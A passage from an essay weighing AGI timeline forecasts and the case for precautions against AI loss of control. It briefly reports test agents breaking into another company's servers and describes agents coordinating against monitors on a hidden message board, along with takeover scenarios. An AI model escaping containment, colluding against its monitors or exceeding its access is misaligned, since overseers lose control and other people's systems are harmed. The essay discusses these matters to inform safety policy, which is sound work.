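| FRI, experts | AGI, by the demanding definition above | median 2050 | if it arrives before 2100 |
| FRI, superforecasters | the same | median 2047 | the same |
| Metaculus | "weakly general" AI | August 2028 | about 1,800 forecasters, July 2026 |
| Metaculus | "first general AI system" | October 2032 | about 1,900 forecasters, July 2026 |
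| Kwa | 99% of AI research automated | about 2032 | one model, February 2026 |
| Karpathy | AGI | about a decade away | one person, October 2025 |
| Lifland and colleagues | superhuman AI researcher | probably 2027 | no large deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues | top-expert-dominating AI | 35–65% before 2028 | the same |

FRI's headline date of 2050 is a median that assumes most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The panel gave that a median chance of 80%, so the chance by 2050 is about 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%, and the unconditional median is later.

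The median forecast from AI Impacts, a research group that surveys researchers who publish at leading AI conferences, is 2042. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports an earlier round of the survey, in which Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 researchers in 2023 when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The combined answer gave a 50% chance by 2047. When the question was about automating every occupation, the date was 2116. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the two dates should have been close. Because the answers shifted by 69 years with the wording, they are not very good evidence for any particular decade.

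LeCun's claim that language models are not a path to human-level intelligence doesn't fit in the table because it gives no date. FutureSearch (2025) quotes Karpathy as saying that what holds back coding agents is "Actually making it work." FutureSearch helped write the forecast behind *AI 2027*, but it expected superhuman programmers to take about three times as long to arrive as its co-authors expected.

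Some of the most alarming statements came in November, after METR reported that the pace of Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training models on human feedback, gave three days of talks and an interview to Patel. By Mowshowitz's account, Christiano thinks AI is on course for very rapid progress, with a potential takeover within 6 to 12 months, and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better. He thinks a takeover could happen in that time, but does not necessarily expect one. Lifland wrote that he was very worried people "might no longer be in control" within 3 to 12 months. Mowshowitz, who is not a sceptic, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and calls a point of no return that year realistic but unlikely.

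### How the AI Futures Project reached 2027

The group's forecast dates have changed a great deal. In December 2025 its model predicted the automated coder for May 2031 and superintelligence for July 2034, according to 一色 in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*. It predicted full coding automation three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027* had, largely because the group now expected AI to speed up research less before automating all of it. By spring, Daniel Kokotajlo had moved his median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. In November, Lifland's median for the superhuman AI researcher went from about 2030 to 2027.

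METR's study of Anthropic was the biggest reason for the last change. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone now makes progress there 1.7 times as fast. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had put the chance of this happening by November at less than 4%.

They then extrapolated the recent trend in "research taste", the ability to choose good experiments, and got a superhuman AI researcher in the second half of 2027. Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its work is automated gave late 2027, and extending its staff's reports of their own productivity gave mid-2028. When the group kept only the runs of its full model that matched a speed-up of 1.7 times, the median date was February 2027. The median was later when the runs also had to match a speed-up of 1.2 times in May.

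The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of them rely on data from one company over the same few months. The conclusion also depends heavily on METR's central estimate. At the low end of METR's range, where the pace is only 1.3 times the old one, the same 80% share would put AI's contribution at a factor of about 1.24. That is within the range of 1.15 to 1.3 that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected for this year, as Mowshowitz reports.

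Even careful forecasters can make revisions this large. In the mathematical model by Li and colleagues, someone who knows every parameter of an accelerating process still can't predict precisely when it will end. The uncertainty stays proportional to the time remaining. If the plausible range is one to three years at first, it will be something like one to three months when the end is close, so forecasters get a precise date only when it is almost too late to be useful.

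### Why the dates differ

The forecasts differ partly because they use different definitions. Metaculus's two dates are four years apart, although the forecasters come from the same website. The question with the later date has stricter requirements, including a system that can assemble a model car. An AI system that does AI research doesn't need hands or knowledge of law or medicine, so it could easily come years before AGI in FRI's sense.

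But definitions can't explain the widest gap. Lifland and colleagues' top-expert-dominating AI is at least as demanding a standard as FRI's AGI, yet they give it roughly even odds of arriving before 2028, while the median date among FRI's experts is 2050. The two groups answered about six months apart, with METR's study in between, and FRI's question also requires most of the panel to agree that AGI has arrived, but these differences seem unlikely to explain two decades. The groups probably disagree mainly about what an automated researcher would lead to. Lifland's group expects it to produce AI that is good at nearly everything within months. Someone who expects shortages of chips, experiments and data to slow that process can accept the group's dates for the researcher and still answer 2050 for AGI.

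The answer also depends on who is asked. People who spend their careers forecasting an intelligence explosion mostly chose that work because they already thought one was likely. Authors at AI conferences know the field, but many work on small parts of it. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* notes that METR shares a building with AI safety groups, including the AI Futures Project one floor above. This doesn't make METR's measurements wrong, but if METR and the AI Futures Project reach the same conclusion, they haven't reached it independently.

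Selection is also a limited explanation. FRI chose its panel's experts and superforecasters for quite different reasons, yet their median forecasts are only three years apart.

### How past forecasts turned out

Each camp can point to the other's mistakes. In 2016 Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Ten years later, hospitals still train and employ them. In 2019 Musk promised a million Tesla robotaxis on the road by 2020. Other companies now carry passengers without a driver in some cities, but LeCun can still say that no car drives itself everywhere.

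*AI 2027* itself did better than that, though it predicted faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that the measurable quantities had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they raised to about 75% in July. If everything continued at 65%, the scenario's final climb to superintelligence would come between late 2027 and mid-2029, instead of during 2027. However, Lifland and colleagues now think the speed-up from AI is five months ahead of the scenario.

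Cautious forecasters have made the opposite mistake and underestimated progress. FRI says that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress, and few people expected FrontierMath's hardest problems to be solved within fourteen months. Even Cotra, who is not a sceptic, predicted in January that the best 50% time horizon would be 24 hours by the end of 2026, with an 80% chance that it would be below about 40 hours. By early March she already thought her forecasts for software engineering were much too conservative. If Astra's time horizon really is a working week, it reached the top of her range almost four months before the end of the year. Todd estimated in spring that AI was speeding up overall progress about 1.2 times, well below what Lifland and colleagues now infer for Anthropic.

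The forecasts that came true later than predicted were mostly about machines doing a whole job in the world, with patients, pedestrians, insurers and regulators involved, while those that came true earlier were about test scores. This is a good reason to expect AI to take over hospitals and ministries more slowly than its benchmark results suggest, and so to expect any gradual surrender of control to take longer. The pattern is less reassuring about agents that break into servers, because they don't need approval from an institution or regulator.

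Forecasters' record of underestimating progress on benchmarks doesn't show that the next milestone is close. Models can saturate a test faster than anyone expected while still completing only a third of the longer tasks at OpenAI. Nobody has a record of predicting the most important milestone, a superhuman AI researcher, because none has ever existed.

People who forecast cautiously, one year at a time, also tend to have better records. Suppose such a system appears in the tenth year from now. Someone who says every January that it won't come that year will be right nine times out of ten, and someone who always says it is two years away will be right once, though neither knows anything about when it will come. Lifland and colleagues have at least named a year and a definition, so people can check their forecast at the end of 2027, unless the slowdown they are calling for happens first.

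## How much evidence should be needed before acting?

Anyone who wants governments to slow AI down before the end of 2027 is asking them to act on a forecast that nobody can check yet. Whether that is reasonable depends on whether loss of control is likely and whether it is likely enough to justify a particular precaution. People often confuse these two questions, but a precaution can be justified even if loss of control is improbable, just as people insure their houses against fire although most houses never burn down.

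### Small chances of large losses

The philosopher Huw Price thinks public debate about AI neglects a basic rule of safety: the more disastrous a failure would be, the less likely it must be before we can safely ignore it (Price 2024, *Big bang, low bar*).

The usual way to make this precise is to compare expected harm with cost. Let p be the chance of a disaster if nobody takes the precaution, f the share of that chance the precaution removes, H the harm and C the cost. The precaution is worth taking if

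p × f × H > C.

Assume that a set of safety rules costs 100 billion dollars and halves the risk, and that the disaster would cost 100 trillion dollars, roughly a year of the world's economic output. All three figures are assumptions. The rules are then worth their cost if p is above

100 billion / (0.5 × 100 trillion) = 0.2%.

The rules are worth adopting for someone who puts the risk at 1%, but not for someone who is confident that it is below 0.1%. But if the rules removed only a fiftieth of the risk, the risk would have to exceed 5% to justify them. So whether a precaution works matters as much as how likely the disaster is, though people argue far more about the likelihood.

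The risk of irreversible harm strengthens the case for acting early. Governments can end a pause in AI development that turns out to be unnecessary, but they may never be able to reverse a loss of control. Delay also causes irreversible harm. If a pause postpones a cure by a year, people will die that year whom the cure could have saved.

### Why the sum does not settle it

One objection is that this reasoning would justify precautions against any catastrophe somebody can imagine. Philosophers call this problem "Pascal's mugging", after a thought experiment in which a stranger demands your wallet and threatens a harm so vast that even a tiny chance he means it seems to outweigh the money. In the formula, making H a thousand times larger makes the threshold for p a thousand times lower, so even a very improbable disaster would justify precautions if somebody imagined it to be bad enough.

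Price replies that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny. That answers the Pascal's mugging objection only if those probabilities mean something, and Narayanan and Kapoor deny that they do in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They accept that hard evidence of such a risk may come too late, but argue that governments have to set priorities and already give little attention to some speculative risks, such as an alien invasion. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reach a similar view in *AI going rogue?*, a review of 81 peer-reviewed papers on the subject. They found many bold claims with little support, and they think nobody can prove or disprove such scenarios, only judge how plausible they are.

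Price's best answer is the example of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after cold weather had stiffened the rubber seals in its booster rockets. NASA's managers said they aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000. The physicist Richard Feynman asked the engineers, who put it at about 1 in 100. Nobody had run large trials, so the engineers' figure was a rough judgement, but it was much more accurate, since two of the shuttle's 135 missions ended in disaster. The comparison gives AI forecasters too much credit, as Price partly admits. The engineers who warned about the seals had designed the rockets and were talking about a launch the next morning, whereas nobody has designed the systems that worry AI forecasters.

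Huang's estimate of 0% is as unreliable as Hubinger's 10%. But for a precaution with small downsides, we only need to judge whether we can be confident that p is below the threshold, which doesn't require a good estimate of p. If the threshold is 0.2%, it is hard to see how anyone could be confident of that when experts disagree as widely as Hinton and LeCun. For a precaution with large downsides, such as a long worldwide pause, the threshold might be 5% or 20%, and then the lack of an agreed basis for estimating p is a serious problem.

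The comparison with aliens is also weaker than it was, because the incidents of 2026 show that parts of the mechanism exist. They don't show whether it could ever cause $100 trillion in harm.

Price takes his principle too far when he suggests commercial aviation's rate of about one serious accident per 10 million flights as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that might threaten the species. If the limit fell in proportion to the number of people at stake, it would have to be 40 million times lower for the whole species than for an airliner carrying 200 passengers, or one in 400 trillion. No one could show whether a developer had met that limit. His principle works much better as a reason to investigate a risk than as a standard for permitting it.

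The formula also leaves out harm that a precaution might cause. Suppose p is 1% and strict licensing would halve it, but would also give control of the most powerful AI to two companies and a government. If that added half a percentage point to the chance of a permanent tyranny, and we thought tyranny just as bad, the harm would cancel the benefit. LeCun worries about dominant companies writing their own rules, and Jordan told Cerf that the companies calling for regulation would like total control over how it works. Even if they are wrong about the companies' motives, they may be right that regulation could concentrate power.

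### Does the warning crowd out present problems?

Some sceptics think warnings about AI are themselves harmful. According to TVN24's Polish report *Nie zniszczy świata ani rynku pracy*, LeCun told Axios in the spring that a small number of secondary-school pupils are depressed because they have read that AI will drive humanity extinct. If so, that harm matters, but an accurate warning would cause it too.

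The more common complaint is that regulators who spend their time on extinction won't get round to harms that are already here. Prospect's list of these harms includes floods of low-quality machine-made content, the theft of intellectual property, data centres' heavy energy use, lost jobs and the power of the companies.

Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025), a commentary from the Washington think tank, makes the argument in a moderate form. It accepts that developing superintelligence before anyone knows how to align it would be extremely risky. But it says that researchers and officials have limited resources and should spend most of them on more urgent harms, because there is still plenty of time. In July 2025 it saw "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research even as well as an ordinary technician. That has dated badly. Agents at OpenAI now complete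 about a third of their longer research tasks, so the ranking needs a new defence. (Brookings discloses that Meta is one of its donors.)

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether such messages have this effect on the public. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them in Britain and the rest in the United States. Some participants read five headlines, with opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in one newspaper's style so that differences in tone wouldn't affect the result. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome, how likely the outcome was, and how much it would matter.

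Reading the existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. It didn't consistently reduce their concern about immediate harms, which people rated as more likely than catastrophe regardless of what they had read.

In the second experiment, however, people who had read the existential headlines did rate the impact of immediate harms lower, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, as the distraction theory predicts. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests, three or four will look significant by chance at the usual 5% level. After they corrected for this, the result narrowly missed significance. In the third and largest experiment, the rating instead rose by a statistically insignificant 0.11 points, though this was not an exact repeat because it had no British participants.

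This is good evidence against the idea that frightening headlines make ordinary readers forget about bias or jobs. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, goes much further and concludes that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful, saying in a University of Zurich statement that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

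The experiments measured reactions to a few headlines, not to months of coverage. The main results also come from asking people to rate each danger separately, which let them rate every danger highly. Parliaments and foundations have limited time and money, so they have to set priorities. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, notes that the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention are still unknown.

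There is only indirect evidence on whether fears of extinction distract legislators from present problems. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) point out in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on present problems such as deepfakes but vetoed the one about catastrophic risk. President Biden's executive order on AI also covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the distraction claim is largely unsupported, but concede that some trade-offs are real. Uuk is not a neutral party, since he works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 call for a pause. Bareis and colleagues read the same vetoed bill as a sign that speculation was steering American policy. We can't know from either reading what legislators would have done if nobody had mentioned extinction.

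*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages on 1,063 people. It argues that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public pressure, and that concern rises more when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health. The study predates Coxon's resignation, which may have changed how the public responds. But if its argument is right, people who fear an AI takeover have a practical reason to talk about present harms as well.

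### Who has to prove what

According to 박, LeCun said in Seoul that developing AI is safer than building jets, given suitable safety standards. Jordan takes chemical engineering as his model. Both appeal to industries in which the company, not its critics, has to make the case for safety.

A manufacturer must satisfy a regulator that a new airliner is safe before it carries passengers. A drug company must show in human trials that a medicine works and that its benefits outweigh its side effects. In Europe, the operator of a large chemical plant must explain to the authorities how it will prevent a major accident. In each case, the burden of proof falls on the company rather than the public. On the night before the space shuttle *Challenger* flew, engineers argued for hours against launching, but their managers overruled them. In effect, the engineers had to prove that the launch was unsafe,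 which wrongly reversed the burden of proof.

Software companies have mostly escaped this discipline. Müller observed in 2020 that firms with a digital background are used to testing their products on consumers without fear of liability. He also thought that people who work on ethics tend to overestimate the threat from new technology and underestimate what existing law can do, so his views do not fully support either side.

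The engineering standard supports much of what LeCun and Jordan say about the attack on Hugging Face. Aircraft makers test prototypes away from other people, whereas OpenAI's tests reached another company's servers. But the same standard undermines their reassurance, because an engineer who calls a failure "totally preventable" still has to show that the repair works, and LeCun's comparison with jets depends on safety standards that AI doesn't yet have. Ordinary engineering discipline doesn't rule out slowing down either. American regulators grounded Boeing's 737 MAX for 20 months after two crashes. OpenAI's pause in September lasted 11 days, though nobody had died.

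Swoboda and colleagues argue that we may need to study takeover scenarios to find out which kinds of human carelessness matter for preventing an AI disaster. They are responding to the argument that we can prevent such a disaster by preventing carelessness and recklessness, without devoting much effort to takeover scenarios. For example, a laboratory that had never considered that AI agents might cooperate against its monitors wouldn't think to look for a message board the agents were using to coordinate.

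The psychologist Steven Pinker's remedy for a doomsday computer is "don't build one". This is sensible advice, but somebody has to recognise such a design as dangerous in time and have the authority to refuse it.

The comparison with other industries also creates problems for the worried side. Engineers can test a wing until it breaks, but nobody has an accepted test for whether a future AI system will stay under control. Requiring developers to prove that it will could therefore amount to a ban. Drug regulators also accept dangerous side effects when the disease is worse, so applying their standard to AI would mean counting what it might cure.

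Some institutions don't put the burden of proof on the person who wants to act. The philosopher Heather Douglas, whom Price quotes, contrasts emergency rooms with criminal courts. Doctors accept many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, but courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. Most research has had something like the court's presumption of innocence, which makes sense while the worst outcome is a failed experiment. It makes much less sense for a test in which an AI can break into other people's computers, whatever one thinks about superintelligence.

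### What both camps could accept

Some precautions are worth taking at almost any estimate of the risk. *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* disagree about nearly everything in the long run, but in 2025 their main writers set out their shared views in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They all consider alignment unsolved and think people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned. They also agree on several measures, which the table combines with the sceptics' demand for better engineering.

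| Measure | A sceptic's reason | A worried person's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Tested containment and prompt reports of incidents | Bad engineering let the agents out | More capable agents could do far more damage |
| Independent audits and protection for whistleblowers | Companies exaggerate and hold too much power | Developers may miss or hide misalignment |
| No AI in sole charge of critical systems | Present AI is unreliable | A handover may be hard to reverse |
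| Government staff who can track progress | Officials needn't take an executive's word | Somebody outside would notice an intelligence explosion |
| Legal protection for independent researchers | Large companies don't control the evidence | More people look for faults |

LeCun and Huang, who are stronger sceptics than Narayanan and Kapoor, have not endorsed this list. LeCun might object that audits favour companies rich enough to pay for them. Applying the rules only to developers of the most powerful models, as Asterisk proposes for its transparency requirements, would partly answer that objection.

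When they reached the agreement, all of them also thought that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, and Lifland has since moved his forecast for a superhuman AI researcher to 2027. The case for the agreed measures doesn't depend on the date, because an auditor is useful whether AGI comes early or late, but the case for a long pause or a legal speed limit does. Both would require far greater sacrifices than an audit, and someone who expects AI to remain normal for decades has little reason to accept them. The two groups would first have to agree on what evidence should change their minds. In 2025 they said they were working together on measurements that could distinguish between their two predicted futures before either arrived.
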